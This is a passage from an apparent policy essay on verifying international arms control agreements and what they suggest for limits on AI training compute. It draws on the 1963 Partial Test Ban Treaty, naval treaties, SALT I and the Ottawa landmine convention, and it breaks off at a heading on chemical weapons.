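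### Telling military from civilian uses

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) rates 24 weapons technologies on two scales. "Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. "Integration" is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else monitors would learn.

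| | Few, specialised uses | Used throughout the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to limits | Warships, artillery, aircraft: limits checked by spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections, at tolerable risk | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970: almost no limits |

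Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle.

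A technology's position on these scales can change. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit missiles in 1972, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the missiles themselves. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched its space rockets and military missiles from similar pads, often with the same boosters. By 1971 the missiles were in silos, and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different. On this account, governments can sometimes make a technology easier to verify by changing how they deploy it.

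Military AI belongs in the dead zone. Civilian and military models are made with the same chips, data centres and training methods, and a few adjustments may turn one into the other. AI is also spreading through offices, factories and armed forces, because an extra copy of a model costs almost nothing to make. An inspector with access to a model's inner workings could therefore learn about many other products and weapons. Vaynman and Volpe did not rate AI in their study, but they also place it in the dead zone and suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices such as weapons.

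A limit on large training runs, by contrast, can cover civilian and military models alike, so inspectors would only have to tell large training runs from other computing. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles. Spies could have checked such a ban, but it would have harmed every economy. States that capped training would also give up civilian benefits, and integration would remain high, since one data centre may hold trade secrets, customers' data and military work. I would put large training runs nearer to warships than to cyber weapons, because they are fairly easy to distinguish but risky to inspect closely.

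### When governments change

A government's willingness to accept inspectors can change within a year or two, much faster than technology does. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) attributes much of this to domestic politics. It counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest makes a government harder to predict.

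She argues that governments can do without a formal agreement when they are confident of each other's restraint, and won't sign one when they are confident the other will cheat. Political upheaval weakens both kinds of confidence. States that used to trust each other "hedge" by writing down their understanding, with light monitoring. States that expected cheating may now risk a deal, but only with intrusive monitoring in case the other side does cheat.

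The INF talks took the riskier approach. In late 1986, Soviet advisers were trying to judge how President Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's election losses would affect his policy. American officials were arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. The two sides signed the treaty in December 1987 without needing to trust each other.

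Upheaval can also make an agreement harder to keep by lowering the discount factor, the weight states give to future payoffs. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the longest delay in detecting violations that still leaves the agreement workable. This fits Vaynman's finding that wary rivals insist on intrusive monitoring. Washington and Beijing would probably insist on it too, so a political opening for an AI agreement would be of little use if nobody had built the monitoring tools by then.

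### What outsiders can check about AI

Most proposals start with computing hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two reasons: frontier models need huge amounts of computing power, and computing on that scale is detectable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, sets out three tasks in its *Summary* (2026): tracking the chips' locations, verifying that they are not being used for large-scale training, and certifying the results of tests on models.

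New chips are the easiest to count. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a government could do better. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, have no known owner.

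Electricity use and cooling equipment reveal large data centres. Satellites can reliably find those that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Smaller ones are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they still have to find out what it is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current with a sensor clamped to one AI chip's power supply. A detector that had learned only the patterns of permitted work, such as answering users' queries, flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, whereas a secret site might stay hidden for years.

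The test used one chip and a small model, and the operator did not adapt its disguises to the detector. An operator who secretly ran training while inspectors were recording permitted work could also blind the detector without setting off an alarm. The detector gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours, a rate that would produce more than 1,100 an hour across 10,000 chips. However, inspectors could look for simultaneous alarms on many chips, which a large training run would cause. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes no false alarms, and they acknowledge that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain because a state might be punished while complying.

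Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance: security features inside chips, taps on the connections between chips, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Another proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would monitor the link between a whole data centre and the outside world. These methods are at very different stages:

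| Method | What it could reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records and satellite images | Who owns chips; where large sites are | In use |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Long used elsewhere; effectiveness for AI unclear |
| Security features inside chips | What a chip has run | Some versions common; not yet secure enough for verification |
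| Current sensors | Whether a chip is doing undeclared training | Tested on one chip |
| International chip register | Where every new chip goes | Proposed |
| Network taps and monitoring of outside links | Data moving between chips or leaving a site | Proposed |

*Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that states could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections could often replace missing technology in the meantime. But inspectors in a data centre might learn how a company builds its models or find a way to steal them.

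Narrower inspections would expose fewer secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors visit only the largest sites, where they could check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering. This resembles the missile sensor in the INF talks, which checked one fact and revealed little else. A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying would also reduce the risk, but after the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq, a government might reasonably doubt that the inspectorate would stay neutral.

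### What is hard to check

Better algorithms can undermine a limit on computing power even if everyone complies with it. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips today and researchers halve the requirement every year. After three years it needs 1,250, which would fit in a building that satellites might miss. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the computing requirement falls, the search for hidden sites will fail before other parts of a verification system. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, so political resistance could cause failures sooner.

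Small training runs are already largely beyond the reach of verification. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are meant for runs that use thousands of chips for several months. Extending them to every university and small company would be much more intrusive and would require checking far more places.

The purpose of a computation is even harder to establish. A current sensor may show that a chip is training a model, but probably not whether the model is learning to design vaccines or weapons. Baker and colleagues also warn that proving a model stayed below a computing limit would not prove that the limit had reduced the danger.

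A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy. At one byte per number, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a state steals a model, or hides a copy of one it promised to delete, there is no training run for inspectors to find, so they could only look for the chips that run it.

### Whether spying is enough

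If intelligence agencies could check compliance with an AI agreement by themselves, the two governments could avoid the trade-off, as they did with battleships. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalent chips. Baker and colleagues think that intelligence, like each of their other five methods, could verify compliance alone if fully developed. But they call its effectiveness unclear and note that other countries would find its evidence hard to check.

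Finding a building is also easier than knowing what happens inside it. Vaynman and Volpe quote a senior American official who said in 1967 that spies could often locate nuclear plants, but that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection".

Intelligence gathering might therefore be enough to verify a limit on the number or size of large data centres, which are slow to build and hard to hide. It would not be enough to verify a ban on certain training runs inside them. Limiting the data centres themselves would require fewer inspectors but give up more of AI's civilian benefits. The two governments might also disagree about how much inspection they need. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States pressed for inspections in the Cold War partly because its own society was easier to spy on than the Soviet Union's, and it may see a similar imbalance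 with China.

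## Leaving out the part that cannot be agreed

Governments that cannot agree how to check one part of a ban can drop that part and sign the rest. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did this in 1963 with the Limited Test Ban Treaty, also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty. They had spent five years trying to end all nuclear tests, but in July they settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which left underground tests legal.

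### Seven inspections or three

An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so instruments abroad could not always distinguish the two. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors every year. American officials believed that a country could otherwise hide underground tests of less than five kilotons, about a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. The two sides argued for years about the number of visits.

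| | Visits a year the United States and Britain wanted | Visits a year the Soviet Union would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Until late 1962 | 12 to 20 | 3 at some times, none at others |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| 15 July 1963 | No new figure | None |

The December figures come from President Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). The April figures are in a joint letter from Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

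Part of the trouble was a misunderstanding. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted what he took to be an American offer of two to four inspections. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had discussed inspections with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. Dean insisted he had mentioned eight to ten, only two of which had to be in areas without earthquakes, which may be where the "two" came from. Khrushchev wrote back in January that he thought inspections unnecessary and had agreed to two or three only to get a treaty. He felt he had made a serious concession, but the Americans now told him it was too small.

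His main objection was that inspectors would spy. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an outline of its published records on arms control under Kennedy, he maintained that more than three visits a year would amount to espionage. This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precautions on the inspectors' journey, as long as they could confirm they had reached the right place. But he admitted that a tremor might occur next to a sensitive defence installation, and could say only that the two sides would work something out.

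Unmanned seismic stations, or "black boxes", seemed to offer a way round the problem. Khrushchev proposed three sites in the Soviet Union. Kennedy objected that all three were outside the regions with the most earthquakes, where the stations would be most useful for telling earthquakes from bombs, and Khrushchev agreed to move two of them. Kennedy's science adviser still thought the stations could not replace inspectors, because scientists knew so little about Soviet earthquakes.

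By April the two sides were only four inspection visits a year apart, but they could not agree on a compromise of five. In their joint letter, Kennedy and Macmillan blamed this partly on a dispute over what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to agree on the number of visits and leave the details for later. The Western governments wanted to know first how inspectors would work, since seven visits under tight restrictions might reveal less than three without them. Both sides were also reluctant to make concessions before they were sure of getting a treaty.

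### The fallback

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British envoys in Moscow that he would not allow any inspections. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, saw no use in arguing. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he and his British colleague replied that their governments would prefer a full ban on nuclear tests but would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water "as a first step".

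They had this answer ready because President Eisenhower had proposed a similar ban four years earlier, in 1959. In September 1961, just after the Soviet Union broke a joint testing moratorium that had lasted since 1958, Kennedy and Macmillan offered to ban atmospheric tests. In August 1962 the US government instructed Dean to seek a full ban first and to propose the narrower one if the superpowers could not agree on inspection.

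Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Each side could detect most tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater from outside the other's territory. In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), Kennedy said the treaty banned "only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police".

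Khrushchev had earlier wanted to combine the narrow ban with a five-year moratorium on underground tests. Kennedy refused in a *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, saying he would not ask the Senate to approve a treaty that the parties would discard if they failed to agree on underground tests.

After Khrushchev ruled out inspections, the negotiators finished in ten days, working from an Anglo-American draft of August 1962. The United States gave up a clause permitting peaceful nuclear explosions in the three environments, and in exchange the Soviet Union accepted a clause permitting withdrawal from the treaty.

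The US Senate approved the treaty on 24 September 1963, by 80 votes to 19. That was 14 more than the two-thirds it needed, according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Senate Votes to Ratify Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The day before, senators had voted 75 to 17 against a reservation from Barry Goldwater that would have made ratification depend on the Soviet Union withdrawing its nuclear weapons and military personnel from Cuba, according to Voteview.

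Kennedy won over doubtful senators partly by promising to keep testing underground. In his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), he gave "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" that underground tests would continue vigorously, with all the money and staff they needed. He also promised to keep the weapons laboratories strong and to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests if the Soviet Union cheated. The exemption for underground tests made the treaty easier for both sides to accept, because it kept inspectors out of the Soviet Union and reassured Americans who thought their country still needed to test.

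### Why three powers joined

By 1963, the five states that had nuclear weapons or would soon have them were at very different stages. The table uses the yearly counts in Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*. "Atmospheric" includes a few underwater tests.

| | Atmospheric tests to end of 1963 | Underground tests to end of 1963 | Atmospheric tests from 1964 | Underground tests from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
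| **Joined** | | | | |
| United States | 217 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| **Refused** | | | | |
| France | 4 | 5 | 46 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 |

The United States was giving up atmospheric testing, which it needed less than any other country did. Kennedy told the Senate that his country had more experience of underground testing than any other, and that the superpowers' tests since 1959 had not substantially changed the balance between them. If atmospheric testing continued, other states could use it to develop weapons more cheaply and quickly than they could underground. A leading country that expects others to catch up therefore has a reason to accept a ban. Kennedy also wanted to reduce fallout, the radioactive debris from explosions, and to slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

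The Soviet Union's motives are harder to establish from American documents. The treaty let it keep inspectors out and stopped American atmospheric tests. The Soviet Union had also just carried out 136 atmospheric tests in two years, so it could accept a pause. Three days into the talks, Harriman cabled home another explanation. He thought Khrushchev was mainly concerned about his quarrel with China, and wanted as many countries as possible to sign so that China would be alone in refusing. This was an informed guess, but Khrushchev did later describe the signatures as "a referendum on all continents", according to Time.

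Britain gave up little by joining. It had not tested in the atmosphere since 1958, and since 1962 it had tested underground with the Americans in Nevada. Macmillan also had political reasons to want a ban. In the winter of 1961–62 he feared a worldwide outcry over new American atmospheric tests, and he agreed to let the Americans use Christmas Island for them only if the announcement came with a new disarmament proposal.

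### Why France and China refused

France had tested nine devices by the end of 1963 and was close to having its own nuclear force. A few days after the negotiators finished, President de Gaulle announced at a press conference that France would not join the treaty. He argued that it would not remove the danger of nuclear war or slow the arms race, and that only full disarmament could. As quoted in Time's *Cold War*, he added that France would not be "diverted from equipping herself with the means of immeasurable destruction" that others had.

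Kennedy had tried to compensate de Gaulle. In his *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, delivered on 25 July, he asked de Gaulle to put off a decision and offered to explore alternatives that might make French tests in the three environments unnecessary. Officials in Washington understood this as possible nuclear assistance but deliberately kept the wording vague. De Gaulle was unlikely to give up atmospheric tests for a promise to explore alternatives, especially since help from Washington would have made his force less independent.

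China had not yet tested a nuclear weapon when its government responded to the treaty on 31 July 1963 by demanding the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. The first measures it proposed included ending all tests, including underground ones, and closing all foreign military bases, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. In a *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) issued the same day, it called the treaty "a big fraud" meant to protect the monopoly of the three powers that had signed it, citing as evidence the dozens of underground tests the United States had conducted since.

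China was right about the American tests, and both China and France were right that the treaty left existing arsenals alone. But the state of their weapons programs probably explains their refusals better than these arguments do. Both still needed to test, and atmospheric tests were quicker and cheaper. Britain also had a much smaller arsenal than the superpowers and could have made the same complaint, but it joined after it had tested its main weapons and secured the use of the Nevada test site. Nobody offered France or China full nuclear disarmament, so there is no way to know whether either would have accepted it.

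### When members can tolerate a hold-out

The treaty could take effect without France or China because only its three original members had to ratify it. The Soviet draft had also listed France as an original signatory, but Khrushchev agreed in Moscow to remove France from the list. If he had insisted on French ratification, de Gaulle could have blocked the treaty.

American officials then had to decide how much Chinese testing they could accept. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*, they agreed at a White House meeting in July 1963 that they would not withdraw if China refused to sign, but would reconsider if China seemed about to test. China tested fifteen months later, and the United States stayed in the treaty.

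In 1964 the United States had 31,056 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had 5,221, while France had 4 and China had 1, according to *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table published by the Indian disarmament campaign CNDP. In August 1963 the Soviet government had argued that two or three bombs would only exhaust the Chinese economy, according to NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*.

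The payoff model can express the general condition. Take the original payoffs, and suppose that a hold-out also costs each member h points a year for as long as that member holds back. Mutual restraint is then worth R − h a year instead of R, and it is at least as good as cheating when

δ ≥ (T − R + h)/(T − P) = (2 + h)/4.

| Yearly cost of the hold-out, h | Lowest discount factor at which members keep the agreement |
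|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 |
| 2 or more | none below 1 |

Here h includes only the harm that a member could avoid by leaving the agreement. A Chinese bomb harmed American interests, but new American atmospheric tests would not have stopped it, so most of that harm does not count. As a result, h was close to zero in 1963. If the Soviet Union had been the hold-out, h would have been so large that no American government could have accepted the treaty.

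Members can therefore tolerate a hold-out as long as they gain more from restraining each other than they lose to the hold-out by restraining themselves. They must also be able to notice when this stops being true and leave in time. The 1963 treaty allowed them to do both, because atmospheric tests are hard to hide and any party could withdraw on three months' notice.

More than 90 governments had signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty by 12 September, Kennedy said at *The President's News Conference* (1963). Most had no tests to give up, so their membership was shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. In Time's view, most were signing for political effect, and it cited Israel, which was working on a bomb. The long list of members made France and China look isolated, but neither has ever joined. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

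### Whether testing just moved underground

Critics often say that narrow treaties only redirect effort from a restricted activity to an unrestricted one that serves the same end. This is called substitution, and the 1963 treaty seems at first to be a clear example. The three members stopped testing in the atmosphere and conducted another 1,199 tests underground. By Fedchenko's counts, they carried out 474 tests in the eight years before 1963 and the same number in the eight years after it.

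The equal totals are a coincidence, and the countries behind them moved in opposite directions:

| | Tests of all kinds, 1955–62 | Tests of all kinds, 1964–71 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 251 | 338 |
| Soviet Union | 203 | 133 |
| Britain | 20 | 3 |

The earlier period also includes the moratorium, when none of the three tested for nearly three years, so the totals understate how often they tested during the rest of that period.

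The Americans had largely moved their testing underground before the treaty. They conducted 57 underground tests in 1962, 43 in 1963 and 45 in 1964, so the ban barely changed the pace of their underground testing. The Soviet Union replaced only some of its atmospheric tests with underground ones. It had conducted only two underground tests before the treaty, then carried out nine in 1964 and 18 in 1966, compared with 78 atmospheric tests in 1962 alone.

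How much it mattered that the treaty left out underground tests depends on the treaty's purpose. Atmospheric tests exposed the world's population to more radiation than any other human activity, whereas underground tests rarely release radioactivity, according to the UN radiation committee UNSCEAR in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*. Moving the tests underground therefore succeeded in reducing fallout, though French and Chinese tests still added to it. The treaty did little to stop the development of new weapons beyond making it slower and more expensive.

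Substitution also followed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers in five navies. For other warships, it set only a maximum size of 10,000 tons and a maximum gun calibre of 8 inches. Navies could still build any number of cruisers, and they soon began building them to the maximum size and calibre. Britain and the United States tried and failed to limit cruisers at Geneva in 1927, but they and Japan agreed on limits in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Despite the competition in cruisers, the 1922 treaty restrained the most expensive part of the naval race, because a cruiser was much cheaper than a battleship and could not fight one on equal terms.

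The 1972 interim agreement on missiles, part of the SALT I accords, fared worse because it froze the number of launchers but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States had begun deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970. By 1975 it had put three-warhead Minuteman III missiles in 550 silos, which gave it 1,100 more warheads than single-warhead missiles would have, without building any new silos. The Soviet Union soon followed with missiles that carried even more warheads each.

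The agreement left both countries free to continue this build-up but did not cause it, since the American programme was older. Extra warheads served the same purpose as extra missiles and were cheaper to add. They also made a surprise attack more tempting, because one missile could now destroy several of the enemy's in their silos. The substitute was at least as dangerous as what the agreement had restricted, which was not true of cruisers or underground tests. A limit on training compute would also need to restrict something more dangerous than whatever countries would turn to instead.

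### First step or last

Kennedy presented the Partial Test Ban Treaty as a beginning. He and Macmillan had written to Khrushchev in April 1963 that agreement on one question would "inevitably help to create confidence" and make others easier to settle. Critics of partial deals fear instead that a limited success satisfies the public and removes the pressure for a full agreement.

Later treaties are only weak evidence for Kennedy's view. The Outer Space Treaty followed in 1967 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Senate approved by 83 votes to 15 according to Voteview, in 1968. In 1974 the superpowers also agreed to limit the size of their underground tests. But the first two treaties grew out of efforts that began before the test ban and might have succeeded without it. In September 1962 American officials announced their aim of keeping the arms race out of space, and talks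 on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons began that December.

On nuclear testing, the critics have the better evidence. Governments did not agree on a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it is still not in force. The pressure for a ban in the early 1960s came largely from fear of fallout. Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that explosions in the three environments caused "grave concern to all peoples of the world". Once the superpowers moved their tests underground, people had much less reason for that concern. Kennedy's promises to the Senate also let the weapons laboratories keep their money, staff and test sites, which gave them a continuing interest in opposing a full ban.

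The critics' argument holds only if a full ban was achievable. By July 1963 it probably was not, since Khrushchev had ruled out all inspections and no American negotiator had offered to accept fewer than seven. A subtler version is that the West weakened its position in August 1962 by announcing that it would accept a partial ban, which let Khrushchev refuse inspections and still expect a treaty. The timing does not fit this version well, because he offered two or three inspections in December 1962, four months after the announcement, and withdrew the offer only the following summer.

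If the narrow treaty did reduce pressure for a full one, the damage came later, when better instruments had made underground tests easier to identify but fewer people were demanding an end to them. Cruisers, by contrast, were still expensive to build, so the governments that had limited battleships to save money had the same reason to negotiate again, and they agreed to limit cruisers eight years later. These few cases can support only a tentative rule, but a partial agreement seems more likely to lead to a fuller one when the activity it leaves out keeps causing the harm that brought the parties together.

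## How a single clause can decide whether a state joins

The negotiators of the 1963 test ban treaty could leave out underground tests because a ban on all other tests was still worth having. Some disputed provisions are harder to drop. A contested clause is a provision whose presence, absence or wording decides whether a state joins. It can be as short as the word "laboratory", which divided the superpowers at Reykjavik in 1986, or the phrase "legally binding", which divides governments in talks on autonomous weapons. In a 2024 text on military AI, it was a paragraph about nuclear weapons.

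### When one clause is enough

A clause can stop an agreement if it would heavily burden one state, the agreement needs that state's consent, and no fix is acceptable to both sides.

Suppose a state would gain g from the rest of a treaty and lose c from the contested clause. It joins only if g is larger than c. The other members gain v if it joins, but any repair costs them d, because it weakens the treaty or encourages other states to ask for the same favour. They agree to the repair only if v is larger than d. In this invented example, g is 3 and v is 2:

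| Version of the clause | Cost to the objecting state, c | Cost to the others, d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5 | 0 | The state stays out |
| Permanent exception | 0 | 4 | The others refuse |
| Two-year delay | 4 | 0.5 | The state stays out |
| Six-year delay | 2 | 1.5 | Both sides accept |

If the six-year delay were impossible, no fix would work. The other states could still go ahead without the objecting state, unless the treaty required that state to join.

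Negotiators have five main ways to repair a clause:

| Repair | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | The treaty exempts a place, a weapon or a state | Other states want one too |
| Reservation | One state excludes or changes the clause for itself | Many treaties forbid it |
| Agreed interpretation | The parties record what the disputed words mean | A later government may read them differently |
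| Delay | The duty starts later | The harm continues, and a later government may not honour the promise |
| Later protocol | The parties settle the disputed detail after signing | They may never settle it |

The 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests took effect only in 1990, once the United States and the Soviet Union had added a protocol with new verification rules.

### Two negotiations at once

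A clause that satisfies every diplomat can still fail to win approval at home. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international bargaining as a two-level game, in which a government negotiates both with foreign governments and with the legislators, officials and interest groups whose approval it needs. Putnam calls the range of deals that would win approval at home a "win-set". An agreement is possible only if the win-sets of all the necessary parties overlap.

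Suppose a president would accept a treaty that gave the army at least four years to replace a weapon, and the other governments would allow up to five. The diplomats could settle on four or five years. But if the president's legislature insists on nine, no deadline is acceptable to everyone, and there is no treaty.

A small win-set can also help a negotiator, who can tell the other side that the legislature will reject anything less. The American Senate makes this threat credible because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block it when all 100 attend. But a negotiator who exaggerates the difficulty may lose a deal that the legislature would have approved, and the other side may stop believing the threat, even when it is true, if it hears it too often.

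### Telling an obstacle from a pretext

A government that dislikes a whole treaty has good reason to complain about just one clause, because that objection is easier to defend than opposition to the treaty's aim, such as banning poison gas.

In terms of the example, a clause is a real obstacle if g is positive but smaller than c, so the state would join if the clause disappeared. It is a pretext if g is zero or negative, because the state would stay out anyway. Outsiders cannot observe g, but they can ask two questions:

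1. Would the state have joined with the clause removed? A precise demand that shrinks during the talks suggests that it would. A demand nobody could meet, or a new objection after each concession, suggests that it would not.
2. What did it do later? A state with a real objection should join once the obstacle goes, and may follow the rest of the treaty in the meantime.

Later conduct is imperfect evidence, since a new government may want different things and a new threat can make an old weapon attractive again.

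### Landmines and the Korean border

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also known as the Ottawa Convention, forbids its members to use, make or stockpile antipersonnel mines. It also forbids reservations. The United States supported a ban in principle but came late to the talks. According to the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank that favoured the treaty, American officials arrived at the final session in Oslo with five demands and insisted on all of them:

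- an exception for Korea
- a waiver for American "mixed" systems, which combine antitank and antipersonnel mines
- an optional nine-year delay
- a clause allowing states to opt out
- permission to sign with reservations

The United States reduced its demand on Korea during the talks. By 16 September, in remarks published by the White House (1997), President Clinton was asking for extra time to deal with Korea. The other governments still refused, and the next day he announced that he would not sign.

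Clinton (1997), in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, gave two reasons for not signing the landmine ban. First, the 37,000 American troops in South Korea and their allies faced a million North Korean soldiers 27 miles from Seoul, and they needed the mines to slow an invasion until reinforcements came. Second, the treaty would also have banned the antitank systems that American forces relied on from Korea to Kuwait.

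The antitank problem came from a definition. The treaty lets members keep antitank mines with a built-in device that explodes when someone tries to move the mine. American systems instead protected antitank mines by scattering smaller explosives around them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (1997) called these smaller explosives anti-handling devices too, but the treaty counted them as antipersonnel mines. Clinton complained that the text permitted other countries' antitank systems but not American ones. He also argued that these American mines were safe for civilians because they destroyed themselves. He said that in thousands of tests, only one had failed to do so on time, and it was an hour late.

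The other governments had reasons to refuse. According to The Spokesman-Review, the treaty already gave members ten years to phase out their mines, so a nine-year delay could have postponed full compliance for 19 years. An exception for Korea would also have been hard to contain, because armies mostly want mines for dangerous borders and other governments could have described their own borders in the same terms. An RFE/RL press review quotes the journalist Charles Trueheart, who thought campaigners in Oslo were more relieved to have kept out American loopholes than dismayed to have lost the United States.

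The contested clauses decided whether the United States joined the land mine treaty, but the treaty could take effect without it. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* reported that 89 countries adopted the text. The treaty needed ratification by any 40 states, and it entered into force in March 1999.

#### Was Korea a pretext?

Clinton probably meant what he said. He reported that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had changed their position three times to bring the country closer to the treaty. He also ordered the Pentagon to find alternatives to the mines in Korea by 2006, the same period he had asked for in Oslo. But Michael Leveck of the Vietnam Veterans of America said in The Spokesman-Review that the administration knew it had never offered anything the other countries could accept.

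The United States did not join in 2006 or afterwards. In 2014 the Obama administration announced new limits on landmines outside the Korean Peninsula (Stohl, *US announces important new landmines policy*), which would be consistent with Korea being its main remaining obstacle. But the Trump administration reversed earlier limits in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). The same article quotes a monitoring report that found American forces may have used antivehicle mines from the air-dropped Gator system in Iran in March 2026. Gator is a mixed system of the kind Clinton wanted to protect in Oslo.

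An exception for Korea might have persuaded Clinton to sign in 1997, but it would probably not persuade the current president to sign today. It is unknown whether the United States would have joined with that exception, because two-thirds of the Senate would also have had to agree, and the Senate never voted on it.

#### Members that left

Five European countries have since left the Ottawa Convention, the first states ever to do so. All of them cited the threat from Russia, Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026) reported. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals at the end of 2025 and Finland in January 2026, and Poland's took effect on 20 February, according to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a senior Polish member of parliament, argued that Ukraine had slowed the Russian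 invasion with almost three million mines. She said that a war would bring mines to Polish soil anyway, and that the only question was whether some would be Polish. Poland now plans to buy almost 15 million mines.

All five had once accepted the same text that Clinton refused, but the danger on their borders had since grown, which made mines more valuable to them. Because the treaty allows no reservations, they could not keep mines on one border and follow the ban everywhere else. This rule stops members from weakening the treaty one exemption at a time, but it also means that a state with one objection has to leave altogether.

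The treaty does not let a withdrawal take effect while the departing state is at war, which may be why Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead of withdrawing. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls the suspension unlawful and says that Ukraine has since made and used antipersonnel mines in breach of its obligations.

Lebanon, by contrast, joined the Mine Ban Treaty on 1 May 2026, in the middle of an armed conflict, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Its government had been interested in the treaty since the early 2000s but said that the security situation prevented it from joining. The security situation evidently did not make joining impossible, though the government may have believed for years that it did. The treaty had 162 members in November 2026, and the 35 states outside it included China, India,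 Russia and the United States.

### The Senate's 28 conditions on chemical weapons

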